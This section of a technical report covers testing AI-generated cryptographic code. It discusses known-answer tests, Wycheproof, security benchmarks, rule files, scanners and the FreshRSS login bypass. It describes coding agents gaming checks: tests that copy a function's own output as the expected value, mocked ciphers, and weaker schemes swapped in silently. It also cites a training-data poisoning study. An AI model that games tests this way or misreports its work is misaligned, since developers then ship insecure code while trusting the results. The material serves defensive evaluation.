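The XOR cipher passes only the round-trip test. In the tampering test, the flipped bit turns the message into "qay 1000", and `decrypt` returns it without an error. Encrypting the same message twice produces identical output, which is 8 bytes long instead of 36.

Whether the tampering test works depends on which byte it changes and which errors it accepts. If it changed the last byte instead of the first and accepted any error, AES-CBC code with no authentication would usually pass. Changing the last byte scrambles the final block, including the padding, and random bytes look like valid padding only about once in 255 attempts. The rest of the time, decryption stops with a padding error, which the test would count as detected tampering. Changing the first byte avoids this because that byte belongs to the IV, so the change only alters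 the first letter of the message. Accepting only `InvalidTag` is a second safeguard, since a padding error would then not count as a pass.

The length test can also pass when the code uses CBC. A 4-byte message produces 32 bytes under either scheme. AES-GCM outputs a 12-byte nonce, 4 bytes of ciphertext and a 16-byte tag, while CBC outputs a 16-byte IV and one padded 16-byte block. An 8-byte message distinguishes the two, producing 36 bytes with AES-GCM and 32 with CBC.

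A test that encrypts the same message twice catches a constant nonce but misses a counter that resets to zero whenever the program restarts. It would also miss a nonce with only four random bytes, padded with zeros to the usual twelve. Even if the test encrypted a thousand messages, the chance of a repeated nonce would be only about 1 in 8,600. A busy service would have a 50% chance of a repeated nonce after about 77,000 messages.

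A test can prove that a program has a specific fault, such as a missing tag check, but no finite number of passed tests proves it is secure. Such tests are often enough to catch a substitution, because the developer knows which scheme the program should use and can test for its distinctive behaviour.

### Known-answer tests

Published test values for AES-256-GCM include a case where the key, the nonce and a 16-byte message consist entirely of zeros. The ciphers in the table would give these results, in hexadecimal:

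| Cipher | First four bytes of ciphertext |
|---|---|
| AES-256-GCM | ce a7 40 3d |
| AES-256-CBC with an IV of zeros | dc 95 c0 78 |
| XOR | 00 00 00 00 |

A full test compares the whole ciphertext and the tag.

To run this test, the developer has to supply the nonce. A well-designed `encrypt` function often doesn't allow that, since it generates the nonce itself to prevent callers from repeating one. But the developer can still test `decrypt` by giving it the published nonce, ciphertext and tag, and checking that it returns the published message.

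Together with the round trip, this also checks `encrypt`. If `decrypt` accepts only genuine AES-GCM and it accepts what `encrypt` produced, then `encrypt` must have produced genuine AES-GCM. This reasoning fails if `decrypt` falls back to another cipher, as orca_core's does. It also doesn't show where the nonces come from.

A developer can test password checking by taking an Argon2id string from another trusted implementation and confirming that the program accepts the matching password. This doesn't test the work factor the program uses for new passwords. The official Argon2id example from Biryukov and colleagues uses only 32 KiB of memory and three passes, which is fine for checking the arithmetic but far too weak for storing passwords.

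A test's expected value has to come from somewhere other than the code under test. A coding agent might run its own function and copy the output into the test as the expected value. That test would pass whatever the function computed, as long as it was deterministic, and would only detect later changes to the output.

A correct function also doesn't help if the application never calls it. An agent could write `hash_with_argon2()`, test it against a published value, and leave the registration page calling `hashlib.sha256()`. The developer can catch this by registering a user through the application and checking the password hash stored in the database. This check works best with the same packages as the live system, because the code may silently fall back to a weaker hash if a package is missing.

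### NIST's test vectors and Project Wycheproof

NIST publishes test vectors, sets of inputs with their correct outputs, for the algorithms it approves. Laboratories use such tests to validate cryptographic products. Some AES tests encrypt a single block, while others feed each output back in as the next input thousands of times, so that one small error changes the final result. The AES-GCM vectors also include ciphertexts with a wrong tag, which a correct program must reject. These expose code that decrypts correctly but doesn't check the tag. Argon2id isn't NIST-approved, so developers have to get its test values elsewhere.

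Google (2016) released Project Wycheproof to test cryptographic libraries against known attacks, and treated weak default values as a significant security flaw. A community now maintains the project. According to C2SP's *wycheproof*, its test vectors cover known attacks, inconsistencies in specifications and implementation bugs. The AES-GCM file alone has 316 test vectors. Google warned at the launch that a library that passes isn't necessarily secure, because the tests cover only the attacks the project tries to detect.

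Wycheproof would miss most of the faults in the earlier cases because the libraries were generally fine, but the program called the wrong function or misused the right one. Running Wycheproof on Python's `cryptography` library wouldn't reveal that an application encrypts its data with XOR.

The vectors are much more useful when an assistant writes a standard algorithm itself. A test vector for ML-KEM can contain an altered ciphertext and the unrelated secret that the standard prescribes for it. The simplified version, which skips the second encryption, would return a different secret and fail. Trail of Bits' *wycheproof* plugin for Claude Code contains instructions for using the vectors, so an agent can run such tests on its own work if the developer installs the plugin.

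### Benchmarks that score function and security separately

In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) wrote 119 small programming tasks in five languages, with separate tests for function and security. For each task, they also wrote at least two solutions, including a secure one that passes all the tests and an insecure one that passes every functional test but fails a security test. The security tests run the program and check the outcome, such as whether hostile input makes it exceed a time limit or read memory it shouldn't.

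The task descriptions don't mention security. GPT-4o wrote working code 80.8% of the time, and code that was also secure 50.2% of the time.

Peng and colleagues also show why it matters to test function and security on the same program. They tested CodeLlama 7B before and after SafeCoder, a training method that had improved security on other benchmarks without hurting performance on separate coding tests. On CWEval, the share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. The secure share of working programs rose slightly, from 45% to 48%. The model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code.

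Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran CWEval on 32 models and collected 380,800 programs. They measured the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that also passed the security tests. Among the newest flagship models, this gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The gap between the rates of working code and secure working code can make progress look smaller than it is. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced working code 69% of the time and secure working code 38% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94% and 66%. The gap only narrowed from 31 points to 28, but the insecure share of working programs fell from 45% to 30%. Santos de Moura and colleagues acknowledge that newer models could have seen the published tasks in training, so some of this improvement may not be real.

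One cryptographic task in CWEval is to check the signature on a token. Across all the models, 73% of the working programs in Go and 71% in C failed its security test, compared with 4% in Python. The insecure programs checked the signature with the right key but accepted any HMAC algorithm. The Python library requires the program to name an algorithm, so almost every Python program accepted only one. Every HMAC algorithm needs the secret key, so an outsider can't forge a token through this fault alone. Several weakness types in CWEval have only one or two tasks, so these rates may reflect this particular task more than signature checking in general.

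*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests complete web applications, with 392 tasks and exploits written by security experts. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original experiments, produced correct programs 62% of the time. On average, the exploits worked on about half of each model's correct programs. A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands the exploits may still have other flaws, so the true share of insecure programs is probably higher.

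SusVibes, the benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, uses 186 features from 100 real Python projects. For each feature, the researchers found a commit that fixed a vulnerability. They then removed the whole feature from the version before the fix and asked a coding agent to write it again. They kept a task only if the old vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. Each task has an average of 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests.

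Claude 4 Sonnet, running in a program called SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. When the researchers told it which type of weakness each task targeted, the second figure rose only to 15.1%. The tasks are difficult by design, because a human developer had already made a security mistake in each one. The results therefore don't give a failure rate for ordinary programming.

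Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* tests newer agents on SusVibes tasks. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for function and security together. A later summary, Uvik's *AI coding agent security benchmark*, puts the best secure score at 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5. Small differences on this leaderboard deserve caution, because Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* reports that the company's scoring had counted one solution as secure even though it failed the required security test.

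| Benchmark | System | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | GPT-4o | 80.8% | 50.2% | 38% |
| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 30% |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |

These totals cover many kinds of weakness and don't measure how often an agent replaces a cipher the developer named. SusVibes does have a category for cryptographic failures, which includes weak algorithms, predictable random numbers and signatures that a program doesn't check properly.

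Two other SusVibes tasks show how code can use sound cryptography and still be insecure. One concerns `verify_password()` in the web framework Django. When an account has no usable password, Django computes a dummy hash so that the response takes about as long as usual. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately, so an attacker could measure the faster response and learn that the username exists. It passed all the ordinary login tests because it still gave the right answer.

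The other task concerns login sessions that a website stores in encrypted cookies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's code decrypts a cookie and reads its creation time but never checks whether the cookie has expired. The code passes a test with a fresh cookie, but a thief could use a copied cookie months later. A test has to present a genuine, expired cookie to catch this flaw.

### When a test replaces the cipher

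Even a well-chosen check is useless if the real cipher doesn't run. Developers often replace part of a program with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared result, so that a test doesn't need a database or a network connection. They can do the same with encryption:

```python
@patch("app.vault.decrypt", side_effect=lambda data, key: data)
@patch("app.vault.encrypt", side_effect=lambda data, key: data)
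def test_save_and_load(mock_encrypt, mock_decrypt):
    save_secret("api_key", b"sk-12345")
    assert load_secret("api_key") == b"sk-12345"
    mock_encrypt.assert_called_once()
```

Both mocks return the data unchanged, so the round trip returns the original secret. The last line confirms only that the program called something named `encrypt`. The test passes whether the real function uses AES-GCM or XOR. A mock can also pass the format check if it returns a string that starts with `$argon2id$`.

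*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Coding agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% of the rest (40,966 of 158,326).

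Part of that difference comes from the projects themselves. Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors to the same project. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for other contributors, which they class as a small effect. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect. Some of the other contributors' code may also be AI-written, since the researchers identified agents by an optional credit in the commit.

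The study doesn't cover cryptography, so it can't show how often agents mock a cipher. But it gives developers a reason to read agent-written tests as well as the code, particularly when the same agent wrote both.

Mocking encryption saves little time, because AES-GCM takes only microseconds for a short message. But a good password-hashing setting slows down every test that logs in, so developers may reasonably use a mock or a fast hash in most of those tests. The project then needs at least one test that registers a user with the production settings and inspects the stored string.

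## Why assistants choose the weaker scheme, and which safeguards help

Most experiments on AI-generated cryptography count weak programs without testing what caused the weakness. Researchers have blamed old examples in the training data, missing libraries, training that rewards passing tests, and repeated revision. Several of these causes may contribute at once, and the evidence for each is mostly indirect.

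### Old examples in public code

Language models learn to program largely from public code, much of which predates current advice on passwords. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide to writing instructions for code assistants (OpenSSF, 2025) quotes the French and German cybersecurity agencies, which blame outdated training code for assistants' use of MD5 and single-pass SHA-256. Balter and Wheeler (2025) also note in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that much of the code models learn from is insecure.

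The Rust experiment provides direct evidence of copying, since Gemini's fixed key was a phrase from an old edition of the library's documentation.

In Rashidi's comparison, the models used suitable password hashes far more often than Stack Overflow answers did. Old examples therefore can't fully explain why assistants choose weaker schemes. Those examples are still online, so if they were the only cause, current models would still be writing plain password hashes. Newer examples or later stages of training must have changed what the models write.

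Training data can cause a model to suggest weak cryptography. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues added specially written files to the training data of code-completion models, which were far smaller than today's assistants. The models then suggested ECB mode for AES, or too few iterations for deriving a key from a password. The researchers could also target the bad suggestions at a particular project. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this to a commercial assistant.

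### Missing libraries

ChatGPT first recommended bcrypt to the two students who couldn't or wouldn't add a library, then gave them SHA-256. Old training examples can't fully explain the switch, since ChatGPT started with the better advice.

However, a missing library doesn't force an assistant to use a plain hash. Codex used only functions built into Python and Node.js, and it still chose PBKDF2 and scrypt. Researchers could measure the effect of missing libraries by requesting Argon2id by name in two projects that are identical except that one blocks the installation of new packages. If missing libraries are a major cause, most substitutions should occur in the blocked project.

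### Training that rewards passing tests

Companies often train coding models with reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, the training system tests it, and the model receives a reward if the program passes. A login test passes whether the program hashes passwords with SHA-256 or Argon2id, so the reward doesn't favor Argon2id.

The reward could even favour SHA-256. Suppose, using invented numbers, that programs with Argon2id pass 90% of the time because the package sometimes fails to install, while programs with SHA-256 pass 99% of the time. If each pass earns one point, SHA-256 averages 0.99 points and Argon2id averages 0.90, so training would gradually make SHA-256 more likely. The effect would disappear if the training system also checked security.

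The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on revising code. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, had GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, revise short programs for ten rounds under different safeguards. They then used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for security losses that scanners miss, such as a deleted input check. The table shows how many sequences of revisions ended with more of these problems than they started with:

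| Safeguard | Sequences with more hidden problems |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 10.4% |
| Keep only changes that pass the tests | 22.9% |
| Keep only changes that pass a scanner | 20.8% |
| Require both tests and scanner | 12.5% |

Keeping only changes that passed the tests nearly doubled the rate. But the percentages are consistent with 96 sequences per safeguard, so the comparison would be 22 against 12, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors, which could be due to chance. Requiring both checks also brought the rate back to 12.5%, which would be odd if each check did harm on its own. The tests only selected among finished programs, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of using tests to train the model.

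Ong and Vikati's results count against this explanation for password hashing. The newer agents they tested have probably had much more of this training than GPT-4, but used no plain hashes in 12 sessions.

### What happens over repeated revisions

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had passed security scans and expert review. One stored passwords and another managed cryptographic keys. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, without human correction between rounds. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds.

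The counts of cryptographic errors below are calculated from the paper's percentages:

| Aim of the prompts | All vulnerabilities | Cryptographic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 124 | 4 |
| New features | 158 | 8 |
| Security | 38 | 8 |
| General improvement | 67 | 3 |

The security prompts and the prompts for new features produced the same number of cryptographic errors. The researchers stress that these errors made up their highest share of vulnerabilities, 21.1%, under the security prompts, but that is because those prompts led to far fewer vulnerabilities of other kinds.

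GPT-4o often replaced calls to standard libraries with its own code, and it introduced deprecated ciphers and home-made password hashing. The original programs were sound and the prompts asked for better security, so these changes weakened an existing design. The paper doesn't include the number of programs affected by each kind of error.

Shukla and colleagues conclude that the model seems unable to recognize such errors, even when told to focus on security. They didn't test recognition separately, though, and Blain and Noiseux's review test suggests that models can often recognize flaws they have just produced.

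Chen and colleagues found less decline in newer models. They counted the sequences for cryptographic programs that ended with more high-severity or critical scanner findings than they started with. The rate was 6.2% for GPT-5-Nano, 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and zero for DeepSeek-V3. These rates are evidence against a steady decline, although the programs had only 30 to 60 lines and the scanner could have missed subtler changes. The study design implies 16 sequences per model, but one out of 16 is 6.25%, so it is unclear how many sequences Claude's 3.8% is based on.

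Neither study measures how often a named scheme remains in the code after revision. An obvious test is a request to make a login page faster, because password hashing is deliberately slow and an assistant might remove it to save time.

### Has a model knowingly weakened cryptography?

To show that a model knowingly used a weaker scheme, a study would need evidence that the model understood the request, could have met it, and knew that its replacement was weaker. The password studies, the Rust experiment, CIPHER and Cloudflare's commits provide no such evidence. A model that can find a flaw when asked may still not apply that knowledge while writing code.

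In one run, Irregular saw Claude decide against using a tool to generate a password. This comes closer to showing intent, but it looks like a shortcut and doesn't show that Claude meant to produce a weak password.

In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when prompts mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, even if the subjects were irrelevant to the programming task. This shows that irrelevant details can affect the security of a model's code. The behaviour could be an accidental result of training, so the finding doesn't establish intent.

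### Rule files for coding agents

Developers can add a rule file to a project to give the agent standing instructions. OpenSSF recommends telling assistants to use high-level cryptographic libraries and avoid home-made code. For Java, it suggests `BCryptPasswordEncoder` instead of a custom password hash. OpenSSF bases this advice on expert opinion and published research, and doesn't report a test of its own.

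OpenSSF also warns that irrelevant instructions can lead an assistant to add unnecessary or incorrect code. One of its sample instructions tells the assistant to "run or simulate" security scanners until the code passes. Only running the scanners is of much use, because a simulated scan is the model's guess at what a scanner would report.

Project CodeGuard is a more specific set of rules. Cisco developed it and donated it to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, as announced in OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026). The main choices in Project CodeGuard's *Cryptographic Security Guidelines & Post-Quantum Readiness* and Project CodeGuard's *Authentication & MFA* are:

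| Purpose | Preferred | Discouraged or banned |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | AES-GCM, ChaCha20-Poly1305 | AES-CBC and AES-ECB discouraged; DES and RC4 banned |
| General hashing | SHA-256 or stronger | SHA-1 discouraged; MD5 banned |
| Passwords | Argon2id with 19 to 46 MiB | bcrypt for older systems only |
| Passwords under FIPS | PBKDF2 with SHA-256, at least 600,000 iterations | Fewer iterations |

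An agent that followed these rules would have to raise the 210,000 iterations Codex chose. It would need the password rule as well as the algorithm rule, because the algorithm rule doesn't advise against SHA-256. The rules are inconsistent about CBC. The first file discourages it outright, while Project CodeGuard's *Additional Cryptography & TLS* allows it if the program also authenticates the ciphertext.

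Neither of the first two files tells an agent to keep the scheme a developer named or to report a replacement. A developer who asks for bcrypt to match an existing database might therefore get Argon2id. A project could add its own instructions:

```text
Hash passwords with Argon2id: 19 MiB, 2 passes, 1 lane.
If the library is unavailable, stop and report the problem.
Do not substitute another function.
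```

This specifies the settings as well as the algorithm, which would help if models mainly follow stated constraints, as the CIPHER researchers suspect. It also covers what the agent should do when an import fails.

Bartlett, in *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, reports Cisco's own test of CodeGuard. Two GPT-5 agents answered the same 2,717 prompts, and one could look up 22 CodeGuard rules. Security scanners reported 415 findings for the agent without the rules and 264 for the agent with them, a reduction of 36%. The number of programs with at least one finding fell by only 28%, from about 283 to 203 (calculated from the published percentages).

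Cisco wrote 680 of the prompts to match its rules, but scanner findings also fell by 59% and 29% on two outside benchmarks. Bartlett gives no separate result for cryptography, and nobody reviewed the programs by hand. A scanner without a rule against hashing passwords with plain SHA-256 would miss that fault in both sets of programs.

Few projects seem to use this option. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) examined rule files for the coding tool Cursor and found that security guidance made up only about 4.4% of the content classified. Another 1.5% posed possible security problems, such as secrets in the file or contradictory instructions.

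### Locking a scheme in place

A separate program can reject an agent's changes when the agent ignores an instruction. Chen and colleagues built one that marks security-critical code before each revision and rejects the change if that code disappears. Combined with tests, a scanner, a limit on the size of changes and feedback from failed attempts, it reduced the rate of hidden problems from 12.5% to 2.1%. However, with these safeguards the agent completed only 77% of the requested revisions.

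A developer could use the same method to lock a call to Argon2id and its settings, which would stop an agent from deleting the call during a later revision. The check would also have to confirm that the registration page still uses the function, since an agent could leave the locked code in place and call something else.

### Libraries that make the choice

A library can prevent some mistakes by removing the choices that lead to them. Python's `cryptography` library offers both approaches:

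```python
# The caller has to supply a fresh nonce
box = nonce + AESGCM(key).encrypt(nonce, message, None)

# The library generates the random value and adds authentication
box = Fernet(key).encrypt(message)
```

With `Fernet`, an assistant can't reuse a nonce or leave out the authentication tag. It can still put the key in the source code.

In CWEval's signature task, programs failed far less often in Python, where the library requires a named algorithm, than in Go. This suggests that requiring one helps, but the languages and the models' experience with them also differ, so the library may not account for the whole gap.

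A safe library may use a different scheme from the one the developer specified. `Fernet`, for example, combines AES-128 in CBC mode with HMAC-SHA256. If the developer asked for AES-256-GCM, `Fernet` would be a sound substitution, but software that expects AES-GCM couldn't read the result.

### Tools that look for cryptographic mistakes

General scanners can miss serious faults, as CodeQL did in the Rust experiment. CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt specialize in cryptography and check Java programs against written rules.

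Language models had mixed early results at detecting cryptographic misuse. In *Exploring Automatic Cryptographic API Misuse Detection in the Era of LLMs*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined 11,940 reports from models and found that over half could be false alarms. Narrowing the task and letting the models correct themselves raised the detection rate to nearly 90%. In *Beyond Rules*, Masood and Vargas Martin (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, beat CryptoGuard, CogniCrypt and a third scanner on two benchmarks but did worse on another.

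Cho, Yu and Woo's *CRYPTBARA* combines the two approaches for Python. The tool first finds calls to cryptographic functions and traces where the keys, salts and settings come from, even across several functions. It then gives GPT-4o-mini this information, the code and 11 rules, asks five times whether the code breaks a rule, and takes the majority answer.

The researchers compared it with Cryptolation, a rule-based scanner, on a benchmark of short programs called PyCryptoBench and on 47 files from real projects:

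| Test and tool | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCryptoBench, CRYPTBARA | 94 | 2 | 7 | 95.43% |
| PyCryptoBench, Cryptolation | 56 | 40 | 0 | 73.68% |
| Real files, CRYPTBARA | 21 | 5 | 3 | 84.00% |
| Real files, Cryptolation | 18 | 8 | 7 | 70.59% |

The F1 score combines missed faults and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

For CRYPTBARA on real files, this is 42/50, or 84%. Its lead there comes from finding only three more faults and raising four fewer false alarms. Cryptolation found 13 of the 15 faults in keys and random numbers, compared with 11 for CRYPTBARA.

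The written rules accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. On PyCryptoBench, GPT-4o-mini missed 26 of the 96 faults when it saw only the code. It missed seven when it also had the rules, and two when it had both the rules and the traced information. With the traced information but not the rules, it missed 31, more than with the code alone.

Because CRYPTBARA relies on rules, it may miss substitutions. Its rule for hash functions accepts SHA-256, so plain SHA-256 in place of Argon2id may pass. Its rule for PBKDF2 accepts 100,000 iterations, a sixth of OWASP's recommendation. The tool also doesn't compare the code with the developer's request. A developer could add the requested scheme and settings as another rule, though Cho and colleagues didn't test that.

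CRYPTBARA may be more useful for finding fallbacks. In one of the researchers' examples, a program encrypts with a fixed key if the user leaves a prompt blank. A scanner can follow the data through that program and still not flag the fallback as dangerous.

### AI audits of cryptographic libraries

By 2026, language models were also finding faults in cryptographic libraries. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) write that models can find vulnerabilities and review code faster and at a larger scale than any human team.

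zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* describes seven bugs that AI tools found in CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of experimental cryptography. People at zkSecurity checked the findings before reporting them, and Cloudflare has fixed all seven. The company sells zkao, the tool that found the most serious one.

That bug affected a scheme in which a message can have a policy such as "finance AND USA". The library splits a secret s between the two conditions, so that a reader must meet both to recover it:

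| Version | Share for the first condition | Share for the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | s − r | r | s |
| CIRCL's code | s | 0 | s |

In the correct version, r is random and neither share alone reveals the secret s, but in CIRCL's code the first share was s itself. Authorized readers could still decrypt their messages because the shares had the right sum, so a round-trip test would pass. CIRCL also wrapped every policy in an extra AND whose first condition every key satisfied. Anyone with a key could therefore recover the first share and decrypt any message.

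Another bug let a program run in a weaker mode than the developer had chosen. The chosen mode requires two parties to share a secret, and CIRCL should have refused to start without it. The check for a missing secret used the condition `modePSK | modeAuthPSK`, which was meant to cover both modes. In Go, `|` combines the bits of the modes' numbers, 1 and 3, which gives 3, so mode 1 skipped the check and accepted an empty secret.

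The tools were much better at finding bugs than at judging how serious they were. Their severity ratings matched Cloudflare's for two of the seven bugs, and were higher for four and lower for one. Cloudflare's ratings reflect its own services, so a bug it rated low could be serious elsewhere. zkSecurity has scanned more than 200 other projects and has over a thousand possible bugs that experts have yet to check. zkSecurity doesn't say how many of the CIRCL candidates were wrong, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate from that work.

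Checking is easier when a test already shows that something is wrong. *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* describes three bugs in Valsorda's new implementation of ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. Known-answer tests were failing, and Claude Code found the cause each time. Valsorda could use those tests to confirm the diagnosis, but an ordinary decryption test wouldn't have let a reviewer do the same for CIRCL's policy bug. He discarded Claude's first fix and wrote a better one. He discloses that Anthropic gave him a free subscription.

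### FreshRSS: a stronger hash that let anyone log in

Replacing an old hash function, as an audit or a rule file may recommend, can create a new fault. In October 2025, the developers of FreshRSS, a program for reading news feeds, replaced SHA-1 with SHA-256 in their login code. After that, the development version accepted any password. PentesterLab (2026) explains the fault, which is also listed in the US vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2025-68402 Detail*, 2026). Neither source attributes the change to an AI tool.

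FreshRSS doesn't send the password itself to the server. The login works like this:

1. The server sends the browser a nonce and the salt and settings from the user's stored bcrypt hash.
2. The browser computes the bcrypt hash of the password, which has 60 characters.
3. It puts the nonce in front of that hash, runs bcrypt on the combination, and sends the result.
4. The server joins the nonce to the stored hash and checks whether the result matches.

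The trouble is that bcrypt ignores everything after the first 72 bytes of its input. The first 29 characters of a bcrypt hash contain the settings and salt, so they are the same for every password the user might enter. Only the last 31 depend on the password. Each character takes one byte, which gives:

| Input to the second bcrypt | What fits in 72 bytes | Characters that depend on the password |
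|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 nonce, then hash | 40 of nonce, 32 of hash | 32 − 29 = 3 |
| SHA-256 nonce, then hash | 64 of nonce, 8 of hash | 0 |
| Hash, then SHA-256 nonce | 60 of hash, 12 of nonce | 31 |

The longer nonce pushed every password-dependent character past the limit. The browser and the server then computed the same value whatever the user typed.

The old version was also weaker than it looked. PentesterLab writes that authentication worked correctly with the SHA-1 nonce, but only three characters of the password's hash had any effect. Each can take 64 values, so there were 64³, or 262,144, combinations. An attacker could have guessed those three characters instead of the password, which would take about 131,000 login attempts on average.

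The developers fixed the bypass by putting the hash first. All 31 password-dependent characters are now used, and the 12 nonce characters that remain still allow 16¹² (about 281 trillion) values, which is plenty to stop someone from reusing an old login message.

FreshRSS didn't need to replace SHA-1. Its known weakness is that attackers can find two inputs with the same output, which wouldn't help anyone log in here. The real problem was that FreshRSS built its nonces and "remember me" tokens from predictable random numbers, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-68932*. The same commit fixed that by switching to a cryptographic random generator. Changing only the generator would have fixed the problem without opening the bypass.

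The faulty code stayed in the development version for about two months and never reached a stable release. FreshRSS had no tests of its login process. A single login attempt with a wrong password would have exposed the fault.

A coding agent could make the same change by following Project CodeGuard's advice against SHA-1. CodeGuard's password rule mentions bcrypt's 72-byte limit, but the agent would have to realize that the limit applies when it edits the nonce, in a line that doesn't mention bcrypt.
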